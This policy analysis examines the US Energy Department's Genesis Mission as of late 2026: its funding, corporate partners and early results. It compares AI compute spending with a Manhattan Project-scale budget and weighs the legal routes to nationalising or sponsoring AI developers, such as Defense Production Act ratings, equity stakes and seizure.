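| 24 November 2026 | Report to the president on progress, and again every year |

Outsiders can check few of these, because the department could finish most of the tasks without announcing anything. It published its challenges on 12 February 2026, as Zhang reported in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (2026). There were 26 of them, well above the minimum. The publication date was almost three weeks after the deadline, but the deadline was for sending the list to Kratsios, so this does not show that Wright was late.

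The August demonstration matters most, since the platform is the reason for the rest. Trump required Wright only to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability for one challenge, if funding was available. At a Las Vegas trade show in January, Gil promised "platform instantiations this year", according to FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*. A month later John Hill, the interim director of Brookhaven National Laboratory, said his staff were building a prototype of the whole platform with data from their particle accelerators and expected to have it ready within a few months. The department had unveiled its platform by the mission's first anniversary, according to Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026). It is unclear whether a working demonstration was ready by 21 August.

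The annual report has to cover "measurable scientific advances", publications, prototypes, partnerships and the state of the platform. These are sensible things to report, but Wright writes the report on his own program and sends it to the president, and the order doesn't provide for an outside evaluator or require anyone to publish the report. On the day the first report was due, the department updated its public *FACT SHEET* (2026), a piece of publicity rather than a review, which credits Genesis with mobilizing the country's scientific enterprise and securing billions of dollars in partnerships.

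### Funding

The first money for Genesis came from a large tax and spending law that Trump signed in July 2025, before the mission existed. The law gave the Energy Department $150 million to work toward "self-improving" AI models for science and engineering. It gave another $115 million to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, to speed up its missions with AI. Most of the $150 million was for cleaning and preparing scientific data, as Zhang explained in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025), although the term "self-improving" may suggest AGI.

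On 10 December 2025, sixteen days after the order, the department announced more than $320 million in awards. The money came from the July law and other existing appropriations, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025). Argonne National Laboratory received $30 million for a consortium that builds scientific AI models, and four laboratories shared $40 million for a cloud service to distribute models and data. Zhang found that the department had first opened some of the awards to applicants in 2024, under President Biden, so the order gave a new name and a common purpose to work that was already partly under way.

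New money has been harder to get. For fiscal 2027 the White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. Wilkinson reported that both chambers of Congress rejected that request. In November 2026 Senate appropriators released a draft that would cap funding for Genesis-related work in three of the department's offices at about $467.8 million. That is about 39% of the request, though the two figures don't cover exactly the same things. Congress had not passed either version by late November, and the department was running on a temporary extension of its 2026 funding, due to expire on 11 December.

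Gil has given committees of both parties briefings, demonstrations and technical help, and he told Wilkinson that he had "no bigger priority" than Congress. Although lawmakers are well informed about Genesis, they have been much less generous than the congressional leaders who funded the bomb in 1944 with almost no knowledge of it. Appropriations normally work this way, which suggests that Congress did not accept the wartime comparison as a reason to act differently.

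About 15 federal agencies have also committed more than $5 billion. An agency can commit only money that Congress has provided or may provide later, so much of the $5 billion is probably research spending that the agencies would have had anyway and have now directed to the mission's challenges. Redirecting that money may be worthwhile, but it does not add $5 billion of new research.

Critics say that Genesis is growing at the expense of other research. At a hearing in December 2025, Deborah Ross, the senior Democrat on the House energy subcommittee, welcomed the mission but warned that the administration's cuts would harm it. She noted that the White House had proposed a 7% cut to the department's Office of Science and had terminated billions of dollars in grants. A year later, Gil was disputing reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission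 Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Ross's point is serious whether or not those reports are right, because AI models for physics learn from experimental results, and funding fewer experiments will leave less data to train them on.

### The companies

On 18 December 2025 the department announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organizations. Such documents usually record an intention to cooperate without obliging anyone to pay for anything. The organizations include most of the leading American AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), chip makers such as NVIDIA and AMD, cloud companies and Palantir.

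Some of the cooperation began before the order, although the agreements came after it. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), the signers had either answered a public request for information or already had active projects with the department and its laboratories. The announcement doesn't identify which companies were in each group, so we can't tell from it how many new partners Genesis brought in.

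In February 2026 the department set up a consortium as a single point of contact for partners. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that members had promised more than $800 million in support by the consortium's first summit, on 22 July. Four months later, industry commitments totaled $2.5 billion, and the number of participating organizations had grown from about 40 to about 70.

Little of this seems to be cash. The companies are contributing computing time, model access, and tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill customers. If they value these at the prices they charge the public, their actual cost is well below $2.5 billion. They may also gain a good deal, since scientists who learn to work with one company's model are likely to keep using it, and partners who pass the vetting can get access to federal datasets that nobody else has.

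Gil said at Brookhaven that the laboratories' computing capacity was insufficient for the mission, and he called the gap between what scientists could use and what they had "massive". Under Genesis, AI companies lend the government what they have already built. This reverses the arrangement the Commission wanted in 2024, in which the government would pay the companies through multiyear contracts to build something new.

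### Results after a year

In its announcement, the department set a goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Trump wrote only of multiplying the return on research spending. Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7% a year, which would be remarkable but far less than most people expect of AGI.

Nobody has explained how to measure whether scientific productivity has risen. When lawmakers asked Gil in December 2025 how they could judge the mission, he suggested looking at its computing capacity, the size and quality of its datasets, how well its models solve problems, and whether scientists adopt them. Computing capacity, datasets and adoption measure the tools or their use. Problem-solving is closer to science, but the department could do well on all four measures without knowing whether laboratories were making more discoveries.

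Gil made much larger claims at the same hearing. He said that AI models could be 100, 1,000 or even 10,000 times faster than traditional systems, and that a rival who adopted them first would be "1,000x better". Such speedups are plausible for particular calculations, such as predicting a material's properties instead of simulating it atom by atom, but not for science as a whole. If simulation takes up half the time of a project and AI makes it 1,000 times faster, the other half takes as long as before, and the project finishes slightly less than twice as fast. To approach a 1,000-fold speedup overall, the department would have to speed up almost everything scientists do, including building equipment and running experiments. The robotic laboratories are an attempt to do this, but they are among the harder parts of the platform to build.

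The most concrete result that the department attributes to Genesis is Aires Tide, a military proof-of-concept flight test vehicle that NNSA (2026) announced in June 2026. Its engineers used AI, supercomputers and 3D printing, and the agency says they got from design to flight testing much faster and more cheaply than usual. A vehicle that flies is better evidence than a memorandum, but this is a single case reported by the agency that built it, and 3D printing can shorten a schedule without AI.

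At Brookhaven, researchers trained a foundation model for nuclear and particle physics on 300 petabytes of data from the laboratory's ion collider. Gil said their results followed the scaling laws he was looking for, meaning performance improves predictably as the model and its training data grow. This suggests that a bigger model would be worth paying for, but it is not yet a discovery in physics.

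By October the department had selected 297 projects for the first year. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes 12 of the more advanced ones, which share $159 million, or about $13 million each. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, will build a detailed computer model of its experimental fusion machine. A team at the University of California San Diego will make a database of RNA structures five times larger, and one at the University of California Irvine will work on mapping underground heat for geothermal power. Gil describes the mission as "a decade-long endeavor", and the department announced its first selections only in July 2026, so it would be unfair to expect findings by December and premature to call the mission a success.

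### "Super Intelligence" and the Manhattan Project

In July, the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) was still about "AI-driven scientific discovery". In its October announcement, the department promised discoveries through "Super Intelligence (SI)", a term that does not appear in Trump's order. Someone who read only the headlines could conclude that Genesis had become the program the Commission wanted, or something more ambitious.

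The projects do not support that reading. In the October text, "SI" mostly appears where "AI" would have in July. The San Diego team will train "SI models" on RNA structures, and Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, will use "SI" to design rugged microchips. A model trained on RNA structures is not superintelligence in the usual sense. The name change does show that by late 2026 officials liked the association with very powerful AI. It would be stronger evidence of a policy change if the department had also set out to build a general system and compared its performance with people's.

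The department has also moved toward openness, which would have alarmed the makers of the atomic bomb. In August 2026 it asked researchers and companies for advice on building Genesis models with open weights, which anyone could download, as Bennet (2026) reported in *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*. In an article in the journal Science, published the day after Trump signed the order, Gil and the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler had already argued that scientists must use AI to produce results that others can verify, with the data, methods and code open to public scrutiny. This is good advice for science, but it would make no sense for a government racing to acquire a decisive weapon before its rival.

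The officials borrowed the Manhattan Project's scale and urgency, but not its single product, secrecy, Army command or, so far, its funding. Genesis has 26 challenges and nearly 300 projects, most of which could succeed or fail without affecting the rest. The sponsors of the 2009 energy bill similarly used the name for a list of separate aims. The Commission's 2024 recommendation is closer to the original because it set the government a single goal, to race to AGI and acquire it.

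## Money and computing power compared with the Manhattan Project

An AI program as large, relative to the economy, as the Manhattan Project at its peak would cost about $130 billion in 2026. Genesis has received nothing close to that, while private companies are spending several times as much on data centers and chips.

### The wartime share in 2026 dollars

The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP in its peak year, according to Stine's report for the Congressional Research Service (2009). Berg and Ho's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, puts the same share at about $122 billion, which implies a GDP of $30.5 trillion in mid-2025. If the economy has since grown by 5% or 6% a year in current dollars, it is now about $32.5 trillion, and 0.4% of that is $130 billion. An error of a trillion dollars in the GDP figure would change this result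 by only $4 billion.

The choice of measure matters more. At its peak, the Manhattan Project also took 1% of federal spending. The same share today would be only about $75 billion, because federal spending is now a little under a quarter of GDP, far below its wartime share. The table uses share of GDP because it better measures the burden on the country.

| | Billions of dollars a year | Share of GDP | Multiple of the benchmark |
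|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project's peak share, applied to 2026 | 130 | 0.4% | 1 |
| White House request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, fiscal 2027 | 1.2 | 0.004% | 0.009 |
| Senate draft's cap on Genesis-related work | 0.47 | 0.001% | 0.004 |
| Capital spending planned by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 | up to 740 | 2.3% | 5.7 |

The White House request is less than 1% of the benchmark, and some of it is for quantum computing. Even the $5 billion that other agencies have committed to Genesis would be about 4% of the benchmark, and much of that is probably existing research money.

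The $740 billion is the sum of the four companies' highest spending estimates: $220 billion at Amazon, $205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $145 billion at Meta (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives a range of $720–740 billion. Each company plans to spend more than the benchmark on its own, including Meta, the smallest spender, which expects to spend at least $135 billion.

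### Why the companies' spending is not a project budget

Capital spending covers long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment, but not most salaries and running costs, which the wartime budget included. It also includes a lot that has little to do with AGI, such as Amazon's warehouses and the servers all four companies buy to host ordinary software or run today's AI for users. Some of the data centers are abroad, so comparing the whole sum with US GDP somewhat exaggerates its relative size.

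The four companies are also competitors. General Groves could shift money and materials between Oak Ridge and Hanford, but nobody can order Meta to use its chips for Google's training run. The companies' combined spending therefore funds several large efforts that partly duplicate each other.

A single developer's spending on computing is closer to a project budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year at that rate, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The yearly figure is about 30% of the benchmark and includes the cost of serving paying customers. Adding it to the $740 billion would count some data centers twice, because Anthropic rents computing power from some of the companies in that total.

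Bigger totals are even less comparable to the benchmark. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* that five companies have committed more than $3 trillion to data centers, leases and energy. This is 23 times the benchmark, but the commitments span many years, while the benchmark covers one year.

### Epoch AI's estimate

Berg and Ho estimated that by the end of 2027 a national project could manage a training run of up to 2 × 10²⁹ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer does while training a model. That is about 10,000 times their figure for GPT-4 and 500 times their estimate for Grok 3, the largest run known at the time. They defined a national project as one that the US government starts, that pools the private sector's AI resources, and that spends a share of GDP like that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks.

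Berg and Ho based their budget on NASA's peak during the Apollo years, not on the Manhattan Project. They assumed three years of spending at 0.8% of GDP, or about $244 billion a year. This is twice the Manhattan Project's share of GDP. It is also twice the peak that Stine gives for Apollo, apparently because Berg and Ho counted all of NASA's spending, including work unrelated to the moon landing.

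They then turned the money into computing power. They assumed that 80% would go to hardware, and that an H100, NVIDIA's standard AI chip at the time, gave 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar. Chips would improve by 30% a year, so three years of purchases would buy as much as 3.99 years at the starting rate (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²). A less precise number format would double the speed, but the chips would reach only 40% of their theoretical maximum. Running them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, gives:

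0.8 × 3.99 × 244 × 10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The arithmetic is right, but the result is about 5,700 times GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵, not the 10,000 times that Berg and Ho give. With the Manhattan Project's actual share, the run would be half as large, about 6 × 10²⁸.

As a check, Berg and Ho projected NVIDIA's sales to American companies. They expected US buyers to spend an average of $230 billion a year on AI hardware anyway, and to acquire the equivalent of 27 million H100s. They say pooling all those chips for 100 days would give 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Under the assumptions of the budget calculation, the total would be nearer 1.9 × 10²⁹, which happens to be very close to their headline figure.

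The private sector was going to buy about as many chips as the national project needed, so most of the project's effect would come from putting those chips under one organization. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling alone would multiply the computing power of the largest project by four or five and bring scaling forward by about a year.

Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City's average use of 5.7. They thought the supply was available, because companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027. The plants might cost about $8 billion, a small part of the budget, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to give its orders priority. Or it could expand one of the large sites already under way in Texas or Pennsylvania.

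Berg and Ho's estimate of 7.4 gigawatts looks too low. In H100 servers, 27 million chips would draw about 38 gigawatts, allowing 10% for cooling and other overhead. More efficient chips would cut that roughly in half. Berg and Ho seem to have reached their lower figure by assuming that a chip doing 40% of its maximum work draws 40% of its maximum power, but in practice it draws a good deal more. The true requirement could be well over 10 gigawatts, more than the planned gas plants could supply. A national project would still be possible, but power would be a harder problem than they suggest, at least for a training run in one place.

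Berg and Ho assumed political support and ample money for a national project, but neither recommended nor predicted one. They named several things that could go wrong. A war over Taiwan might prompt the project and also cut off its chips. A huge new buyer could drive up prices. Developers also need intermediate experiments and trial runs to find out what breaks before they attempt a training run hundreds of times larger than the last, and some of these must happen in sequence. This last caveat is the most serious for a 2027 deadline, because money does little to shorten a sequence of experiments.

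### What happened after the estimate

The government did not start such a project in 2025. If it began buying chips in 2027, three years of purchases would take it to 2029. It could meet the original date only by obtaining chips that companies already have.

Private spending passed the $244 billion government budget that Berg and Ho had assumed. The four companies plan to spend about three times that amount in 2026. Fitzgerald counts more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone, up 84% from a year earlier. Between January and October, the companies raised their spending plans for the year by at least $80 billion, more than 60 times the White House's request.

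The training runs did not grow to match. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had been trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. That threshold is a quarter of the Grok 3 estimate and one two-thousandth of the run that Berg and Ho projected for the end of 2027. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the LessWrong forum.

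"Most" allows for exceptions, and in the same thread Vladimir Nesov argued that Anthropic's largest models, including Fable, probably used more. He also guessed that the company's next big run, planned for January 2027, would need about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. These are an outsider's guesses, but even 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP is less than a hundredth of Berg and Ho's projection.

### Whether a larger run would bring AGI sooner

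Kaplan attributes recent gains mainly to better algorithms. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even with no limits on its research.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents evidence about two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, it practices tasks and gets feedback. Pretraining "loss" measures how well the model compresses text before the later stage begins, and lower is better. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical losses, but their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, yet o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137.

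This is good evidence that a better pretrained model does not always end up more capable. It is weaker evidence about computing power as a whole, because reinforcement learning uses computing power too. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report, also notes that Anthropic didn't reveal how much each new method contributed. Outsiders therefore cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computing in the later stage. Size still seems to help somewhat. Fable 5.2, which has a larger base model than Opus 5.5, scored 179.4 to Opus 5.5's 177.4, though the two models may differ in other ways.

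Anthropic could have paid for much larger training runs, but for most of its models it preferred to use its chips for other things. By Berg and Ho's formula, about $800 million worth of chips and data center could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. If the equipment lasts four years, the 100-day run would use up around $60 million of its value, less than 1% of Anthropic's computing bill for one quarter.

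The Energy Department could, in principle, buy a machine of that size with the $1.2 billion the White House requested, but it could not train a Claude model on it without Anthropic's methods and staff. A comparison of budgets leaves out methods and staff, which may be the hardest things for a government program to obtain.

The claim that a larger run would bring AGI sooner is therefore weaker than it looked in 2025, but it has not been refuted. With the same methods, a model trained on 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be better than one trained on 10²⁶, perhaps much better. Nobody knows whether it would be AGI, because nobody has tried a run that large. But such a run takes time to prepare, and while engineers work through the trial runs, researchers elsewhere may find methods that give a similar improvement on far fewer chips.

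Computing power may do more for AGI when researchers use it for experiments. Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it to test ideas, generate training data and run reinforcement learning. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

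(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

In this model, if a developer quadruples its research computing and keeps the same staff, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.45, or about 1.9. The exponents are assumptions, and the real relationship is surely messier. But the model illustrates why extra computing can be very valuable without a record-breaking training run, and why its returns diminish if researchers and their ideas don't increase too.

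### What federal money would add

An extra $130 billion a year is feasible. It is about 13% of the roughly $1 trillion the United States is spending on defense this fiscal year. Its effect would depend mostly on who gets the money.

If the government spread the money across the industry, the four companies' spending would rise by about 18%. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, an 18% increase equals about two months of growth. If the whole sum went to one developer of Anthropic's size, its computing budget would rise more than fourfold, from $40 billion to $170 billion. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year, so the increase would equal about a year of growth, close to the gain Berg and Ho expected from pooling.

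Both figures assume the chips are available. If factories are already selling all they can make, some of the federal money would raise prices and take chips from other buyers. The DX rating the Commission wanted would not produce more chips either. One favored project could still gain a lot, even if the country as a whole gained little.

Federal money would matter more if private funding ran out. Of the five big spenders that Quiroz-Gutierrez examined (the four companies plus SpaceX, which owns xAI), all but Microsoft spent more on capital investments in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Companies in the Nasdaq 100 stock index lost more than $1 trillion in market value on 30 October, partly because of worries about this spending. A federal program could keep building through a crash that forced the companies to stop. This is a better argument for public funding than the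 claim that the private sector is spending too little now.

These sums don't show who would control the project. Berg and Ho deliberately left open how far their project would rely on the private sector, and their estimate of its computing power is the same whether companies lend their chips willingly or officials take them. But companies that can each outspend a Manhattan Project have less reason to accept strict conditions in return for public money, so a government that wanted to direct their training runs would probably need legal powers as well as a budget.

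## Nationalization or state sponsorship

A government that wants to direct private AI development can buy control, write it into contracts or impose it by law. Each method leaves evidence that outsiders can check, so they can tell nationalization from sponsorship without guessing officials' private intentions.

### Six marks of state control

The traces worth checking are:

- who pays for the work;
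- who owns the models and the computers;
- who employs the staff;
- who decides what to train and when to release it;
- whether rival private projects may continue;
- who may see the results.

A project is nationalized if the state owns it or has the power to decide on training and release. If the state also bans rivals, its control extends to the whole technology. Government funding is weaker evidence of nationalization, and so is having the staff on the government payroll, since a state can control work done by people it doesn't employ.

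| Mark | Manhattan Project | 2024 recommendation | Genesis Mission | Stargate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Government | Government, amount not given | Government, with computing and model access from companies | Companies, an Abu Dhabi fund and lenders |
| Who owns the models and computers | Government owned the main plants and the bombs | Not stated | Government owns its laboratories' machines; companies keep their own models | Companies |
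| Who employs the staff | Mostly contractors | Not stated, presumably companies | Laboratory contractors, universities and companies | Companies |
| Who decides on training and release | President and Army decided what to build and how to use it | Not stated | Energy Department for its own models, companies for theirs | OpenAI |
| Whether rivals may continue | No private rivals in wartime; the 1946 act banned them | Yes, but behind DX-rated orders for supplies | Yes | Yes |
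| Who may see the results | People with Army clearance | Not stated | Vetted users, though the department wants some models open to all | Whoever OpenAI chooses |

The Manhattan Project was a state enterprise by every measure except who employed its workers. The 2024 recommendation specifies only who would fund the AGI project. As written, it is a proposal for state sponsorship, but its terms are loose enough that the executive branch could negotiate something closer to nationalization.

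Genesis is harder to classify. Its core is the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the government owns sixteen of the seventeen and hires contractors to run them, an arrangement that dates from World War II. That core is therefore more of a state enterprise than anything the Commission requested. But Trump took nothing from a private owner to create Genesis, and the order gives the department no say over the models that OpenAI or Google trains for its own customers. Genesis is a public science program with private support. Stargate is private on all six criteria, and is state-sponsored only in the weak sense that Trump promised to speed up its construction and power supply.

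### What "contracts with industry" meant in 1942

Michael Kuiken told Axios that the Manhattan Project consisted of "contracts with industry." He was right about who did the work, but the terms were very unlike anything an AI company signs today. DuPont agreed to build and run the plutonium works for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and it gave up the patents. Its executives did not want to profit from the bomb, partly because critics had called the company a merchant of death after the First World War.

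A contract on DuPont's terms would nationalize AGI. OpenAI or Google would train a model on federal computers for a token fee, and the government would keep the weights and any inventions. Neither company would have an obvious reason to agree, because it would be giving up its main product, whereas DuPont had no plutonium business to lose. We therefore can't tell from Kuiken's comparison which kind of program he wanted.

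The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 AGI recommendation does not ask for a public plant or a government shareholding. The commission did ask for public ownership in its 2025 list, which proposed a publicly owned drone factory as a model for defense procurement and warned that in a war China's industrial base would far exceed America's. The commissioners also proposed a public finance body that could buy shares in companies and guarantee minimum prices for some goods.

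Four of the twelve members changed between the two reports, so the contrast is imperfect. There was also a practical reason to treat the two technologies differently, since the United States lacked factories that could produce drones in wartime numbers but already had the world's leading AI companies. Even for drones, Schadlow argued in *Commercial Innovation, Not Government Production, Will Win Drone War* that production at a government-owned facility would work against the effort to rebuild commercial manufacturing. Her objection is stronger for AGI, because a government laboratory would have to take staff and chips from a commercial industry that is already ahead.

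### Soft nationalization

Governments have many options between leaving companies alone and owning them. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng, 2024), a forecast for the research group Convergence Analysis, argued that the US government would gradually gain control over AI developers by combining such options, and would buy or seize the companies only as a last resort. The forecast does not recommend any of this.

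*Soft Nationalization* lists thirteen sets of policy levers, each ranging from ordinary regulation toward direct government control. Officials might monitor a company's daily operations, limit whom it sells to, allocate its computing power, classify its research or buy its shares. They might also stop key employees from working for foreign rivals or, in an extreme case, require them to work for the government.

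Cheng argued that outright nationalization is unlikely. American policymakers generally believe in private competition. Companies such as Google and Microsoft have integrated their AI laboratories with the rest of their businesses, so the state could not easily take a laboratory without damaging the company. Owners would also resist in court and in Congress. A reader named Akash objected that these reasons treat AI as a normal technology. He thought officials would find a way around the legal and economic obstacles if the government became alarmed enough about superintelligence. Cheng replied that the government would probably want control only over certain uses, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and could get it without owning anything. He expected the pressure to build over two to five years, and thought that whether officials went further would depend on how well the early measures worked.

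Akash's objection is a good one, because almost all of Cheng's obstacles are drawbacks rather than absolute barriers, and frightened governments accept drawbacks they would otherwise refuse. So far, though, events fit Cheng's forecast better. Since 2024, federal officials have tried several of his levers, one at a time, but have not taken over a company.

The term "nationalization" can mislead. The Food and Drug Administration decides whether a company may sell a new drug, but people don't call the US pharmaceutical industry nationalized, because companies still choose their own projects. If the government could order a company to train a particular model, or to supply one on the government's terms, it would replace the owners' judgment with its own. Some of Cheng's levers are powers to forbid, and a government could use many of those before anyone could fairly call the result nationalization.

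### How a DX-rated order displaces others

The priority system the Commission wanted to use gives the government a limited power to command suppliers. It has two ratings, DO and DX. Suppliers must schedule DO-rated orders ahead of unrated ones when delivery dates conflict, and DX-rated orders ahead of both.

Suppose a chip maker can produce 10,000 AI chips a month, starting in January. A cloud company has ordered 20,000, due by the end of February. The Army has a DO-rated order for 5,000 due in March, and a carmaker has an unrated order for another 5,000 due the same month. The chip maker can meet all three dates.

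Then an AGI project places a DX-rated order for 15,000 chips, due by the end of February. The chip maker must accept the order and give the project three-quarters of the chips it makes in the first two months. The cloud company gets the other 5,000 on time. In March, the Army gets its 5,000 and the cloud company gets another 5,000. The cloud company gets its last 10,000 in April, two months late, and the carmaker waits until the middle of May.

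The chip maker must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so the AGI project gets priority for memory and packaging too. The Defense Production Act protects suppliers from damages if obeying a rated order makes them miss other delivery dates, so the cloud company would have little chance of recovering its losses from the chip maker.

The power has limits. The buyer must accept the supplier's normal price and terms, and a supplier may refuse an order for something it doesn't make. American ratings don't bind foreign factories, and TSMC makes most of NVIDIA's advanced chips in Taiwan. A rated order could change which customers NVIDIA supplies first, but it could not make the Taiwanese plants produce more.

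### The Defense Production Act in December 2026

DX ratings for defense are based on Title I of the Defense Production Act, one of three parts still in use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and prioritize them when needed for national defense. Title III lets the government expand production through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. Title VII includes provisions for voluntary agreements with industry and a reserve of executives the government can call into service.

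The act also lets officials demand information from companies. In 2023, President Biden used that power in an order requiring developers to report very large training runs and safety test results. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It related only to the last of the six marks, because it let officials see some results but not decide what the companies trained.

The act no longer allows the government to take property. The original 1950 law did, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The powers to set prices and wages, settle labor disputes, and control consumer and real estate loans expired at the same time.

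Congress had set most of the Defense Production Act to expire on 30 September 2026. On 2 September, Trump signed a stopgap law that funds the government through 11 December (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). A draft of that law from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension of the act among others that end on 11 December. The act therefore probably expires that day unless Congress renews it again. The administration was still announcing new uses of it in mid-October.

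If the Defense Production Act lapses, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts, but they can arguably place new rated orders under some contracts that already carry a rating, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, a guide by the law firm Haynes Boone. The act lapsed in October and November 2025. A company planning a data center around a DX rating would have to allow for another lapse.

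A bill that the Congressional Research Service examined would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031 but let the president use Title I priorities only for a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. If it became law, an AGI program could not get priority merely because the president thought it useful for defense. This might be only a small obstacle, since presidents often declare national emergencies.

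The spending record gives little sign of an AGI program. The July 2025 budget law provided $1 billion for use under the Defense Production Act. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes awards that include up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants and $42 million for a gas pipeline. Trump formally found that transformers and transmission lines were essential to national defense. He made that finding for the electricity grid as a whole, but it covers part of what the Commission called the AI "ecosystem" because data centers need both.

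The Pentagon has asked for much more, about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027. That is nearly a quarter of a Manhattan-scale annual budget, but the largest uses the Congressional Research Service lists are chemicals, minerals and munitions.

### Contracts and shares

The government's control under a multiyear contract depends on the contract's terms. The government could buy ordinary access to a model for five years, or it could require official approval before each release and forbid sales to anyone else. The Pentagon now has little room to sign either kind of contract. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*, a summary of the stopgap law, says that the Defense Department may not use the law's funds to start new programs or enter multiyear contracts unless the law specifically allows it.

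Buying shares looks more like nationalization, though the size of the stake is a poor guide to how much control the government gains. In August 2025, the government agreed to take about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had awarded the company under earlier programs. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Two months earlier, it had gained more say over U.S. Steel through a single "golden share", which it received when Nippon Steel of Japan bought the company and which lets it veto decisions such as moving production abroad.

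In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. Anthropic was not taking part. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of the largest AI companies.

A half share could give officials real power, depending on the voting rules. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta with far less than half of its stock because his shares carry extra votes. If Sanders's public shares carried no votes, Americans would receive half the profits, but the same executives would still choose the training runs. If the shares carried full votes, the government could block almost any decision by the other shareholders, and it would dominate at most companies because private owners rarely vote together.

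### The limits on seizure

The government could also take a company outright, but the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay "just compensation," which courts usually measure by market value. Cheng put NVIDIA's value at $3 trillion in 2024. At that price, NVIDIA alone would cost as much as 23 years of a Manhattan-scale AI program, or about 40% of annual federal spending.

The constitutional rule makes regulating AI companies much cheaper for the government than buying them. Congress can usually regulate a company without paying its shareholders, even if the regulation lowers its share price, unless a court finds that the regulation amounts to a taking. A law requiring licenses for large training runs might therefore cost the Treasury almost nothing, while buying the companies that do them would cost trillions. This difference in cost favors Cheng's softer measures.

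*Youngstown*, the steel seizure case, would also be an obstacle for a president acting without Congress. When the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against President Truman in 1952, the Defense Production Act still included a requisition power. Truman had not used it, and his lawyers called it too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let the power lapse the next year, so a president now has less statutory authority to seize a factory than Truman had.

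Under Justice Jackson's test, a presidential order seizing an AI company would be legally weak, because Congress once granted a similar power and later ended it. An older law, the Selective Service Act, still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain defense orders, but only for goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program. Commercial AI models do not qualify, though Congress could pass a new law allowing the government to seize them with compensation.

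### What officials did in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have the Energy Department test advanced models and would bar developers from deploying models that had not gone through the program. The department would also have to draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The bill would only make nationalization an option to study, but the commissioners had not gone even that far.

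Congress has not passed the bill, which defines advanced AI as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold may be out of date. Jared Kaplan's disclosures about Anthropic's training show that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less.

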